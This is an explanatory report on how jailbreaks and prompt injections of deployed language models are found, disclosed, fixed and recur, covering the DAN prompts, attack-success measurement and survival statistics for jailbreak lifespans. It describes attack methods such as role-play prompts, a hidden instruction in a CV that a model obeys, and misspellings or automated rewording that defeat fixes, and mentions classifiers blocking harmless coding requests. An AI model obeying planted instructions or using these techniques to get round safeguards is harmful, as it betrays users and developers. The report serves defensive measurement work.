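# How fast jailbreaks of deployed language models are found, fixed and found again

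## Jailbreaks, prompt injections and the ways they are fixed

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Their developers try to keep them from helping with tasks such as writing malicious software or building weapons. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get this help anyway. People began sharing jailbreaks soon after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and they have kept finding new ones as developers block the old ones.

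Jailbreaks vary a lot in how much they unlock. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a notice about one of the company's models, sorts them into three grades. A minor jailbreak gets the model to do something that the safeguards block only out of caution. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behavior, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviors. When Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of an unreleased system, it asked for methods that worked consistently across many topics. News that someone has "jailbroken" a model could refer to any of the three grades.

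Unlike a jailbreak, in which the user attacks the developer's rules, a prompt injection is an outsider's attack on the user. Models now read web pages, emails and files on a user's behalf, and an attacker can plant instructions in that material. The user may never notice the attack. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One candidate's CV contains a hidden instruction to approve it, and the model follows the instruction.

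People don't always use these terms this way. Simon Willison (2024), the programmer who coined "prompt injection" in 2022, has complained that people use it when they mean jailbreaking. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) also counts "direct" injection, in which the user types the hostile instructions. Keeping the term for planted instructions is more useful here, because jailbreaks and planted instructions need different remedies. An attacker may still need both, since a planted instruction works without a jailbreak only if it asks for something the model would do for anyone, such as forwarding an email, and not for something it normally refuses. Planted instructions can also reach more people than typed ones. Brodt and colleagues point out that one poisoned page can compromise every user whose assistant reads it.

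Jailbreaks and prompt injections have no complete fix, unlike some older software flaws. In SQL injection, for example, an attacker smuggles commands into a database through an ordinary web form, and programmers can reliably prevent this by making the database treat a given input as data and never as a command. A language model has no equivalent safeguard because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. For that reason, David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully stop prompt injection. OpenAI has called a full solution unlikely, Fortune (2025) reported, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model immune to jailbreaks. A "fix" for either attack is therefore a change to the deployed system that makes a given method work much less often, and anyone claiming a fix should state how much less often.

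### Where a fix can go

A developer can intervene at any of several safeguards between a user and a harmful answer. The deepest is safety training, in which the developer trains the model on examples of requests it should decline, including known attacks, until it declines them by itself. This changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, and the fix may also work against attacks with different wording. It is slow because the developer has to assemble the training data, run the training and check that the new model hasn't become worse at something else. OpenAI retrained the model behind the agent in its Atlas browser, which clicks and types on web pages for its user, after the company's own automated attacks found a new class of prompt injection. It released the retrained model together with stronger safeguards around it.

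The system prompt is much easier to change. It is a set of instructions that the developer, or a company building on the model, places before every conversation. Because it is text, editing it can take minutes. But the model receives these instructions in the same stream as everything else. Training can teach the model to give them priority but can't guarantee that it will.

Classifiers are smaller models, separate from the main model, that check requests and answers and block those they classify as harmful. Anthropic trains some of its classifiers on synthetic examples of harmful and harmless exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Updating a classifier is faster than retraining the main model. In June 2026, Anthropic took less than three weeks to train and prepare one that blocked a reported technique in over 99 percent of cases.

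Responding quickly in that instance led to more false alarms during routine coding. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the boundary reaches nothing dangerous. It can widen this "safety margin" after a bad report and narrow it later. It narrowed the margin for biology after launching Claude Fable 5, changing the model's classifier so that it blocked far fewer benign requests. A simpler kind of filter blocks known bad phrases, but David C warns against relying on it because an attacker can reword a phrase in endless ways. A classifier trained too closely on one reported attack would have much the same weakness.

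Tool permissions limit what the model can do, and because ordinary software enforces them, they hold even when an attack has completely fooled the model. They matter most for prompt injection. David C relays a rule from an online discussion that when a model reads text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A model sorting emails from strangers would then have access only to tools its owner would give a stranger. Fortune (2025) describes a milder version in Atlas, which has a "logged out mode", in which the agent works without the user's account credentials, and a "Watch Mode" meant to keep the user watching sensitive sites. Tightening a permission can be quick, and removing a feature takes effect at once, but developers don't often remove features because every legitimate user loses them too. In an extreme case in June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to suspend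 Fable 5 for everyone.

Account monitoring works after the fact. The developer looks for patterns of misuse across many conversations and can close the accounts responsible. Closing an account removes one attacker, but the method still works for others, so monitoring by itself hardly counts as a fix. It does limit how long attackers can experiment, which matters because they usually have to refine an injection before it works. David C suggests watching for failed tool calls as an early sign of an attack in progress.

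A claim that a company "fixed a jailbreak in two days" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which part of the system the company changed. Updating a filter in two days is plausible, but retraining a model that quickly would be remarkable.

### One turn of the cycle

The "Do Anything Now" (DAN) prompts are the best-known early case. They spread in the winter of 2022–23, and users asked ChatGPT in them to play a character exempt from its maker's rules. For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) gathered 1,405 jailbreak prompts from Reddit, Discord, websites and public datasets, covering December 2022 to December 2023. The earliest DAN prompt in their collection dates from January 8, 2023, on a Reddit forum for sharing prompts. About a month later, variants were appearing on other forums and on Discord.

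In this case, publication followed discovery almost directly. A finder can instead report privately, and Anthropic now takes such reports through HackerOne, a platform that connects companies with outside security researchers. A third option is to tell only friends. Shen and colleagues found Discord users asking each other not to post certain prompts in public, apparently to avoid detection. One family of prompts took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit.

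Once a developer hears of a method, it has to triage the report by deciding whether the problem is real and how urgent it is. In mid-2026 the industry still had no agreed standard for doing this. Anthropic has drafted a 0-to-4 scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks. The score rises with how far the method takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, and how easy it is to use and to find. A method that offers nothing beyond existing tools scores 0, and the assessment stops there. The developer can raise a score but not lower it. It might raise one when a jailbreak exploits something so basic to the model that a repair will take a long time.

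The person who reports a jailbreak and the model's developer can disagree about whether it is one. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* covers a hacker who claimed to have broken Fable 5 shortly after its launch. Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak. The developer is not neutral in such a dispute, and a report it dismisses won't appear in any record of how fast it fixes jailbreaks.

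Tests by Shen and colleagues on three dated versions of GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, show when DAN and similar jailbreaks were largely fixed. They combined five prompts from each of the eleven largest families of jailbreaks with questions that OpenAI's policy prohibited. On average, the prompts obtained an answer 69 percent of the time on the March 2023 version, 67 percent on the June version and 10 percent on the November version.

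OpenAI's change seems to have made the model react to the jailbreak prompts. Without any jailbreak, all three versions answered about 41 percent of the same questions, so the model had not become stricter about the questions. When the researchers attached the blocked prompts to a harmless sum, one plus one, the November model refused that as well. Reacting to the prompts would also explain why the fix was brittle. Misspelling a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts raised the best success rate from 48 to 86 percent, and an attacker typically needed fewer than ten rewordings to improve on the original.

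### Why outsiders rarely see a fix

OpenAI had not announced this safeguard. Shen and colleagues were able to infer it only because OpenAI kept snapshots, dated versions of a model that stay unchanged so that people can compare them with later ones. The change happened at some point in the 146 days between the June 13 and November 6 snapshots.

Most users don't use a fixed snapshot but a product whose name stays the same while the model behind it changes, so someone who tests "ChatGPT" in March and again in November may be testing two different systems. Even with a snapshot, the developer can change the classifiers around the frozen model. Safeguards can also act without any visible sign. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology site relying partly on other outlets' reporting, developers whose requests were flagged by Fable 5's safeguards in its first days got weaker responses without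 being told. Anthropic reversed this on June 11, 2026, and now openly sends such requests to another model. Before that, an outside tester could easily have mistaken a block for a poor answer.

A security flaw in conventional software usually gets a severity score and a number in a shared public catalogue, and the vendor cites that number in its update notes. Most jailbreak fixes get neither a number nor a note. Outsiders generally learn of a fix when an old attack stops working, but an attack can also fail by chance or because a setting has changed.

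### Attack success rate

The usual evidence that a method works, or has stopped working, is its attack success rate, the share of test requests for which it obtains the forbidden help. This rate depends on who judges the answers, which requests the tester chose and how many tries each request got.

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, gave eight automated judges the same 1,040 responses, produced by running one attack on two Llama models from Meta. The attack's measured success rate ranged from 1.9 to 7.7 percent, depending on the judge. Two judges disagreed about which model was more vulnerable, while a human annotator found little difference between the models. One of those two judges had counted refusals as successes, mostly because the refusals mentioned bombs or other weapons. The attack was weak, and the judges agreed on about nine in ten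 responses. When the researchers tried a far stronger attack, all eight judges ranked it well above the first.

The judges look less accurate on hard cases. In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count a jailbreak as successful only if the model gives a complete answer to the original question. They labeled 330 responses by that rule, leaving out obvious refusals, and tested eight existing judging methods on them. Accuracy ranged from 29 to 81 percent. About 78 percent of the responses were failures, so a method could score 78 percent by labeling every response a failure, and one did exactly that. The method from the DAN study, rebuilt on a newer model, also missed every real success. The drop Shen and colleagues measured in 2023 is too large to be an artifact of judging, especially given the refused sum, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

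The choice of requests matters as much. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found that a published set of 160 "harmful" requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten requests that supposedly broke OpenAI's rules on political activity, they judged only one a clear violation. The DAN study has a similar problem. Without a jailbreak, GPT-3.5 answered 97 percent of its questions on political lobbying but under 1 percent of those on fraud, so any average over such a set depends on how many questions cover each topic.

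An attacker's chance of success also depends on the number of tries. If a request has probability *p* of getting through once, and tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that a 1 percent chance per try becomes 98 percent over 392 tries, the number used in one published attack. The paper describing that attack had compared it with a rival that got a single try. By the same formula, a fix that stops 99 attempts in 100 still lets at least one through 63 percent of the time if the attacker can make a hundred independent attempts. This is one reason account monitoring matters, even though it doesn't fix the vulnerability.

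Using the same judge before and after a fix doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected measured rate as

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where α is the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognizes and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example two systems both have a true rate of 50 percent, and the judge is right 80 percent of the time on each. It makes different kinds of mistakes on them, though, and reports 60 percent for one and 46 for the other. They had compared different systems, but two versions of one model raise the same difficulty. Retraining can change how a model words its refusals, and judges do stumble over unfamiliar ones: earlier researchers had noticed two judges frequently marking a safe habit of Claude 2.1 as harmful. A tester who wants to credit a fix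 with a fall in the success rate needs to check the judge against human labels on both versions.

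## The quantities that describe the speed of the cycle

Once a tester can tell whether a jailbreak method works on a given day, they can measure the speed of the cycle mostly by recording dates and subtracting them. But a claim that developers now fix jailbreaks "faster" could refer to any of several intervals, and one can shrink while the others stay the same or grow.

### Dates and intervals

A full record of one method on one system has seven dates. The last column gives them for an invented case, in days from discovery.

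| Event | What it means | Day |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Someone outside the developer first gets the method to work | 0 |
| Report | The developer learns of the method, from the finder or in some other way | 10 |
| Acknowledgement | A person at the developer confirms the report | 13 |
| Publication | Enough detail is public for others to reproduce the method | 20 |
| First change | The developer first alters the deployed system in response | 24 |
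| Tested fix | A test finds the success rate below a stated threshold | 40 |
| First working variant | An altered form of the method works on the changed system | 45 |

Time to fix runs from the day the developer learns of the method to the day it has a tested fix, and is 30 days here. A company that counted only to its first change would report 14 days. Lifespan runs from publication until the method stops working, and is 20 days here. The defender's lag runs from discovery to the tested fix, and is 40 days here. It covers the whole period when someone outside the company could use the method, including the days before the company knew of it.

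Recurrence is the return of a blocked method in altered form. It can be measured as a delay (5 days in the invented case) or, across many methods, as the share that return within a set period. Both measures depend on a rule for which variants count as the same method. Effort to break is the expert time, queries or money that someone needs to find a working jailbreak under a fixed protocol. It can't be calculated from dates, because the finder in the invented case might have worked for ten minutes or for a month.

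Changing one date at a time shows that these measures are only loosely related. If the finder had waited until day 38 to publish, the lifespan would have dropped from 20 days to 2 without the developer working any faster. If the report had arrived on day 30 and the fix still on day 40, time to fix would have fallen from 30 days to 10. The developer could truthfully advertise that improvement, but attackers would have had the method for just as long. If the finder had waited three months before doing anything, only the defender's lag would have grown, and if a variant had not appeared until day 100, only recurrence would have changed.

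The effort needed to find a jailbreak can also change independently of the other quantities. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. The testers still broke every system, and the figures don't show how long any developer took to fix the jailbreaks.

### Finding the dates

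Software security has kept such records for much longer. CERT/CC, an American centre, has taken reports of software flaws and coordinated their repair since 1988. Its *Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle* tracks six events: the vendor learns of the flaw, the vendor has a fix ready, the fix is deployed, the public learns of the flaw, a way of exploiting it becomes public, and someone observes an attack. It leaves out discovery because the process begins only once somebody knows of the flaw.

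For conventional flaws, these dates hardly have a usual order, so recording a few is not enough to infer the rest. Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction v6*, a 2020 study, followed 473 flaws that attackers had exploited. The most common sequence of events accounted for only 16 percent of them. For more than half, exploit code was available by the time the flaw appeared in the public catalogue. Jailbreaks may well be as irregular, since a finder can publish first and report later, or never report.

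CERT/CC distinguishes having a fix from deploying it because users of traditional software install fixes themselves, and attackers can exploit the delay. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) studied Firefox fixes that appeared in the browser's public source code a median of 19 days before they were released to users. Attackers can use a published fix to locate the flaw, and Anthropic's model Mythos Preview produced its first working exploit from such a fix in just under an hour. The developer of a hosted chatbot avoids most of this problem by installing the fix itself and publishing no code for attackers to compare.

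Even for a hosted model, the two dates can be far apart. Shen and colleagues found that the version of GPT-3.5 dated November 6, 2023 largely blocked the DAN prompts. But Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, note that the model's general name still pointed to the June version until February 16, 2024. Any software that called the model by that name therefore kept using the vulnerable version for 102 more days. A deployment date is of little use unless the record also names the product.

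Some of the dates needed to measure the cycle are secret, and others don't exist because the event never happened. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes a universal jailbreak that Barton-Cooper reported to the developer SpaceXAI in October 2025. The only response was an automated reply, which shouldn't count as an acknowledgement. The paper also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic require secrecy from participants in their bounty programs for weapons-related jailbreaks, and that Anthropic requires it even after a fix. If a method stays secret, only the developer knows its time to fix, and it has no lifespan because it is never published.

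Discovery is the hardest date to establish. Google Cloud had to time attacks on software flaws from the first publicly dated attack, and it warned that attackers may have begun earlier. Similarly, someone may have discovered a jailbreak before its first known use, so a lag counted from that use is a minimum. The lag can also be negative if a company finds a method itself, as OpenAI did with Atlas, and fixes it before any outsider discovers it.

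### Hard cases

Whether a change counts as a fix can depend on the threshold. If a change cuts a method's success rate from 90 to 10 percent, a threshold of "below 10 percent" narrowly excludes it, while "down by at least four-fifths" includes it. The main set of prompts that Shen and colleagues tested still averaged 10.3 percent on the November version, although 39 of the 55 fell below 10 percent individually. Three prompts from smaller families still worked more than 80 percent of the time. An absolute threshold can also miss a real improvement if the rate was already below it. Anthropic reported that new safeguards for its browser agent cut the success rate of an automated injection attack on Claude Opus 4.5 from 7.6 to 1.4 percent, which a 10 percent threshold would not register. Readers can apply their own threshold if a record gives the rates before and after.

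Repeated attempts make an attacker more likely to get past a fix, but the chance rises more slowly than it would if each attempt were independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from the security firm Gray Swan, in which a strong injection succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63 percent with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have been about 38 percent with ten and 99 percent with a hundred. Presumably some tasks were much easier to attack than others, and extra attempts did little against the hard ones.

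A fix may cover only one kind of harm. Davies reports that it took five hours to get help with biological misuse but ten minutes to get other harmful content. The success of older attacks also varies by subject. The methods that Chu and colleagues ran on GPT-4 succeeded on average 24 percent of the time for terrorist content and 53 percent for disinformation, although the models they tested answered only about 8 percent of either kind of question without a jailbreak. Each category should therefore have its own ending date. If a new classifier stops a universal jailbreak for biology, the method is fixed for biology but may still work for fraud. A single ending date for the whole method should be the last of the category dates, because an earlier one would record the method as fixed while people are still using it.

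Sometimes a developer withdraws a vulnerable model before fixing it. The withdrawal ends the period in which attackers could use the method, but it doesn't count as a repair. If the model never returns, observation of the repair time stops on the day of withdrawal, with no fix recorded. Claude Fable 5 needs an entry for each measure. Anthropic released it on June 9, 2026, suspended it on June 12 after the government's order, and restored it on July 1 with a classifier that blocked the reported technique. Attackers lost access three days after the release, and the fix reached users 19 days later.

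A method's lifespan can also end when a developer replaces a model without trying to fix the jailbreak, in which case there is no time to fix to record. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) measures a "carry-over rate", which is the share of one model's reliable jailbreaks (prompts that break it at least nine times in ten) that break a second model as reliably. The rate was higher between models built on the same base model than between models built on different ones. A new model may also resist a jailbreak because it is less capable. Huang and colleagues ran eleven older methods on twelve models and found that smaller models sometimes resisted complicated jailbreaks because they couldn't follow the instructions and gave incoherent answers.

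Methods are harder to record when the developer disputes their validity. The report that led to Fable 5's suspension came from Amazon researchers, who had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic said at first that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and it described the findings it had seen as benign or minor. It later found that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, but it still blocked the technique. The method counts as a jailbreak because the safeguards were meant to stop such requests, if only out of caution, though by Anthropic's account it was a minor one.

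A jailbreak's severity can change while the model stays the same. Anthropic's draft severity scale rates a jailbreak against the tools available on the day of the assessment. In one of its hypothetical examples, someone jailbreaks a model into finding Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious at that time if no other tool could find the flaw. It now scores zero because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

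A disputed method therefore needs a dated rating from each side, and any average is worth computing both with and without the disputed cases. An outside assessor would help more. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, has proposed that the National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards reproduce each reported jailbreak and its variants, test them on models from across the industry and assess their severity.

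### Methods that outlast the study

Almost any study of jailbreak lifespans will end while some methods still work. A method that worked when last tested at month 12 is known only to have a lifespan of at least 12 months. Statisticians call this censoring. Leaving such methods out biases the result toward those that stopped working early, and treating the last test as the end of the lifespan also makes lifespans look too short.

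Censoring also occurs when a method stops working at some unknown time between two tests. If a prompt came out on January 8, 2023, worked on OpenAI's June snapshot and failed on the November one, it lasted between 156 and 302 days. More frequent tests narrow the range. Chu and colleagues repeated theirs every two weeks.

Indirect evidence is a poor substitute for testing whether a jailbreak still works. Shen and colleagues found that one highly effective prompt had stayed online for more than 240 days, but a prompt can stay online long after it has stopped working. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) treats users' votes on a jailbreak-sharing site as a signal of success over time, though users may not change their votes when a prompt fails.

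The Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical researchers use to estimate how long patients live after a treatment, can account for jailbreak methods that still work when the study ends. Each time a method stops working, the estimator takes the share of methods still under observation that kept working and multiplies it by the earlier shares. In an invented example, four of six published methods stop working after 1, 2, 4 and 8 months. The other two still work when last tested, one at 6 months and one at 12.

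| Month | Methods under observation | Methods that stop | Estimated share still working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 0.83 × 4/5 = 0.67 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.67 × 3/4 = 0.50 |
| 8 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 × 1/2 = 0.25 |

The method last tested at 6 months counts until then and drops out afterwards, which is why only two remain under observation at month 8. The median lifespan is the time at which the estimate first falls to one half, so it is 4 months. The mean is the area under the survival curve. Because the curve hasn't reached zero by month 12, the example gives the mean only up to that point:

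(1 × 1) + (0.83 × 1) + (0.67 × 2) + (0.50 × 4) + (0.25 × 4) ≈ 6.2 months

Averaging only the four methods that stopped would give 3.75 months. Counting the last tests as endings would give 5.5.

The estimator assumes that the methods that drop out would have fared like the ones that remain. This fails if a developer retires models because they are easy to jailbreak, since the methods that drop out might have lasted longest. The simple version also assumes that each method was tracked from publication. A study that starts with prompts still in circulation misses the ones that stopped working within days. Chu and colleagues took their hand-written prompts from the top of a site's vote ranking, which is a good way to find strong attacks but would give a poor sample for estimating lifespans.

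Jailbreaks also tend to stop working in groups. When the GPT-3.5 name began pointing to a new version on February 16, 2024, all but one of the attacks that Chu and colleagues were tracking on it became less successful. Success rates hardly changed on GPT-4, whose name kept pointing to the same version. If ten methods stop working after a single update, they are closer to one observation than to ten. The survival curve may still be about right, but the usual margins of error will be much too narrow because they assume that each method stops working independently.

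The same statistics work for effort, with attempts taking the place of months. Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful to a Fault*, gave an automated attacker up to ten strategies for each harmful task and recorded which one succeeded first. A task that withstands all ten is like a method that outlasts the study, since an eleventh strategy might have worked. Their summary measure, restricted mean jailbreak discovery (RMJD), adds up the share of tasks broken so far, D(s), after each strategy *s*:

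RMJD = D(1) + D(2) + … + D(10)

If an attacker eventually breaks 60 percent of the tasks on each of two models, the ordinary success rate is the same for both. But the sum is 6 for a model on which the first strategy breaks all of those tasks, and 0.6 for a model on which only the tenth does.

### How often at least one method works

An attacker needs only one working method, so one useful measure is the share of time during which at least one public method works. This share depends on how often new methods appear and how long each keeps working.

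Assume that methods appear at random, independently of one another, at an average rate λ, and that their mean lifespan is L. Let S(*s*) be the share of methods that still work at age *s*. The chance that a method appeared during a short stretch of time d*s*, a time *s* ago, and still works today is λS(*s*)d*s*. The chance that no working method dates from that stretch is 1 − λS(*s*)d*s*. Multiplying these chances over every stretch of the past gives exp(−λ∫S(*s*)d*s*), the chance that nothing works today. The integral is the area under the survival curve, which is the mean lifespan. The result is

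share of time with at least one working method = 1 − exp(−λL)

If attackers find one new method every 20 days and methods last 10 days on average, λL is 0.5 and the share of time attackers have a working method is 39 percent. The share is below 50 percent because some methods overlap. If the developer then halves the mean lifespan to 5 days while attackers double their output to one method every 10 days, neither λL nor the share changes. The developer could correctly report that methods last half as long, but attackers would have a working one just as often as before. If attackers' output had stayed the same, the share would have dropped to 22 percent.

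In practice, neither arrivals nor endings are independent. New methods probably cluster after a model's launch, or after one publication inspires imitations. Clustered methods overlap more, so the formula overstates the share. It also overstates the share when one update stops several methods at once. If methods arrive at random once every 20 days on average, and an update every 20 days stops all of them, the mean lifespan is again 10 days but the share is 37 percent. With an arrival every 5 days on average, the difference is larger: the share is 75 percent, while the formula gives 86 percent.

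Other departures from the formula's assumptions make the share higher than predicted. An overloaded developer may take longer to handle each report, so lifespans lengthen as new methods arrive faster. If even a small fraction of methods never stop working, they accumulate and the share climbs toward 100 percent. A short study could easily miss this, because its estimate of the mean lifespan leaves out any time a method keeps working after the study ends.

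The formula also leaves out methods that finders keep private, and it gives a minor jailbreak the same weight as a universal one. Someone worried about biological weapons would need to count only the methods that get a model to answer questions on that subject, and their arrival rate and lifespan may be very different.

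## How long published jailbreaks keep working

Researchers have mostly tested public jailbreaks on successive versions of a model, or on one product at several dates. A full estimate of how long jailbreaks last would be harder, because it would require following a sample of methods from the day each became public until it failed. The results so far depend heavily on the kind of attack. Most of the prompts that people wrote by hand in 2023 had stopped working on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 by early 2024. An automated method from 2023, which writes new prompts for each model it attacks, still got harmful answers from Anthropic's models on 5 to 9 percent of requests in 2026.

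### Three versions of GPT-3.5

The DAN study is still the best-documented case. Shen and colleagues found 1,405 jailbreaks among 15,140 shared prompts, relying largely on users' labels, so the collection holds what people believed to be jailbreaks. The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, nearly four in five of which posted only once. The researchers took five prompts from each of the eleven largest families: the earliest, the latest, the most typical and two chosen at random. They tried each one five times on each of 390 questions. They also tested 129 prompts from smaller families.

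Takemoto (2024), in *All in How You Ask for It*, used the same three snapshots of GPT-3.5 and the same 390 questions, but counted an attack as successful if any one of 24 hand-written prompts from the DAN collection got the model to answer the question. Takemoto also ran an automated method that rewords each question afresh until the model answers, with at most 25 attempts. The first four rows of the table come from Shen and colleagues and the last two from Takemoto.

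| Attack success rate, percent | March 2023 | June 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large families, average prompt | 69 | 67 | 10 |
| Large families, best prompt | 100 | 100 | 48 |
| Smaller families, average prompt | 64 | 61 | 16 |
| Smaller families, best prompt | 100 | 100 | 87 |
| Any of 24 hand-written prompts | 77 | 66 | 51 |
| Automated rewording | over 80 | over 80 | over 80 |

In the first four rows, nearly all the loss occurred between June and November. Prompts from smaller families remained slightly more effective, perhaps because OpenAI had seen fewer of them.

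The share of questions on which at least one of 24 prompts worked fell less steeply, to 51 percent in November. It would have been 92 percent if each prompt had an independent 10 percent chance of working, but the successes clustered on certain topics. The prompts got answers to every question on political lobbying and legal opinions, but to only 3 of 30 on physical harm and 2 of 30 on fraud. GPT-3.5 answered most of the lobbying and legal questions without any jailbreak, so many of the successes that remained in November did not depend on one.

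The two studies also judged answers differently. For questions asked without a jailbreak, Shen and colleagues counted 42 percent of answers from the November version as successes, while Takemoto counted only 34 percent of the questions as answered, even after asking each one 25 times. The rates are therefore comparable only within each study.

One highly effective prompt stayed online for 240 days, judging by the dates of posts. Its success rate of over 95 percent was measured on versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 frozen in March 2023, so the 240 days are not the time OpenAI took to block it.

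Some of the prompts are also newer than the November snapshot. In five of the eleven large families, the latest prompt appeared after November 6, 2023. If such a prompt fails on that snapshot, it didn't stop working there, because the snapshot came first. It may have worked on some other version, or it may never have worked. This affects too few of the 55 prompts to explain the drop from 67 to 10 percent, but the drop is not purely due to jailbreaks expiring.

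Users may have noticed a change before November, but the evidence is weak. People had posted new variants of the original DAN prompt since January, and the last one in the collection dates from October 11. Shen and colleagues suggest that the variants may have stopped because of continued patching. Users could also have moved on to the longer, more elaborate prompts that were spreading by then.

### Fixed prompts and fresh wording

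The gap between fixed prompts and automated rewording is widest on the most important questions, such as those about fraud and physical harm. On the November version, the 24 hand-written prompts got answers to 7 percent of the fraud questions, while Takemoto's automated method got answers to 67 percent. For physical harm, the figures were 10 and 77 percent. On a separate set of 50 harmful requests, the hand-written prompts succeeded 8 percent of the time and the automated method 80 percent. When the automated method succeeded on the main set, it took about four attempts on average.

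These rates are probably too high. Takemoto acknowledges that a question can lose its original meaning when a program rewords it, and a model may then willingly answer a milder question. Huang and colleagues later found that several similar methods did much worse than first reported when a judge checked whether the answer met the original request. But Takemoto used the same judge for all three snapshots, so a lenient judge alone doesn't easily explain why the hand-written prompts became less effective and the automated method didn't.

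Takemoto also tested a simple fix, which surrounded each request with reminders to behave responsibly. The model stayed the same, so any change in the success rate can be attributed to the fix. The success rate fell from 51 to 36 percent for the hand-written prompts, but only from 81 to 75 percent for the automated method. Hand-written jailbreaks of that period were long and conspicuous, averaging 555 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) in the DAN collection. The automatically reworded questions were only two or three words longer than the originals, so they contained much less text that could trigger a defense.

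A published jailbreak prompt and the procedure that produces such prompts can therefore keep working for different lengths of time. Between June and November 2023, most of the well-known prompts stopped working on GPT-3.5, but a procedure that anyone could rerun remained almost as effective as before.

### Repeated tests on a live model

Chu and colleagues tested jailbreaks every two weeks on GPT-3.5 under its general name, so their results reflect what people using that name encountered, which results from snapshots don't. They tested only attacks that need no access to a model's internal workings.

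On February 16, 2024, OpenAI switched the model name from the June 2023 version to one from January 2024. Hand-written prompts and most attacks that disguise a request, for example by encoding it, then became much less effective. The success rates of three automated methods that revise their prompts after each failure stayed fairly steady. This agrees with Takemoto's result, though the attacks were different and the model version was later. Success rates also varied slightly between updates, so a single failed test is weak evidence that a method has stopped working.

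The name never pointed to the November version. For someone who used the name, a prompt from January 8, 2023 that still worked on the June version could have kept working for up to 404 days, compared with 302 days for someone who switched to the November version on the day of its date stamp.

Users of the model's general name also missed the version that resisted jailbreaks best. Liu, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Over Time*, ran three automated jailbreak methods on the June, November and January versions of GPT-3.5. The November version refused most often, and the January version was weaker. GPT-4 didn't improve steadily either. Its January 2024 version resisted all three methods best, but the April version that followed was the weakest of the four versions against one method. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, mostly improved from version to version. Alibaba's smallest Qwen models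 became more resistant with each generation, but the newest of the larger ones were no more resistant to these methods.

The November version of GPT-3.5 did worst on another test by Liu and colleagues, which measured whether small changes to a text could make a model classify it wrongly. Even with unaltered text, it labeled only 19 percent of one set of sentences correctly as positive or negative, compared with 87 percent for the June version and 74 percent for the January one. This was partly because it often ignored the required answer format.

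To see whether safety training could cause such a loss, the researchers trained a small Qwen model on about 20,000 safety examples. The model then refused more jailbreaks but did worse on three sets of classification questions. Losses like these give developers a reason to loosen a fix in the next version. This may have happened to GPT-3.5 between November and January, but the tests can't show whether it did.

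Liu and colleagues repeated only the classification tests every week, because running all the attacks that often would have taken too long. The results of those tests also changed abruptly in the week of February 16, which supports the date that Chu and colleagues found, but the tests did not measure how well jailbreaks worked from week to week.

If a model's resistance can fall from one version to the next, a jailbreak that has stopped working can start working again without anyone changing it. A survival curve cannot show this because it gives each method only one ending. A more accurate record would list every period in which a method worked, and all of these periods should count toward the share of time with at least one working method.

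### Tests on newer models

The GPT-3.5 results are out of date, because attackers have better tools than they did in 2023 and developers such as Anthropic now run separate classifiers alongside their models. But more recent tests still show the same difference between fixed prompts and methods that adapt.

In the broadest comparison across generations, Huang and colleagues tested eleven published methods on four Llama and eight GPT models in 2026. Success rates generally fell on newer models, most clearly within a single family. But the researchers ran the same 660 attack prompts on all twelve models. Where a method needed a model to work against, they had used either a small Llama 2 model or GPT-4o mini. An attacker could have used the same methods to prepare new prompts against each newer model, and would probably have done better. The decline therefore shows how well old prompts carry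 over, and may overstate how much the methods themselves have weakened.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) did let the attacks adapt. An attacker model tried to get three Anthropic models to comply with 7,826 harmful requests. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful. The table gives the success rates.

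| Attack | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Search through many rewordings | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

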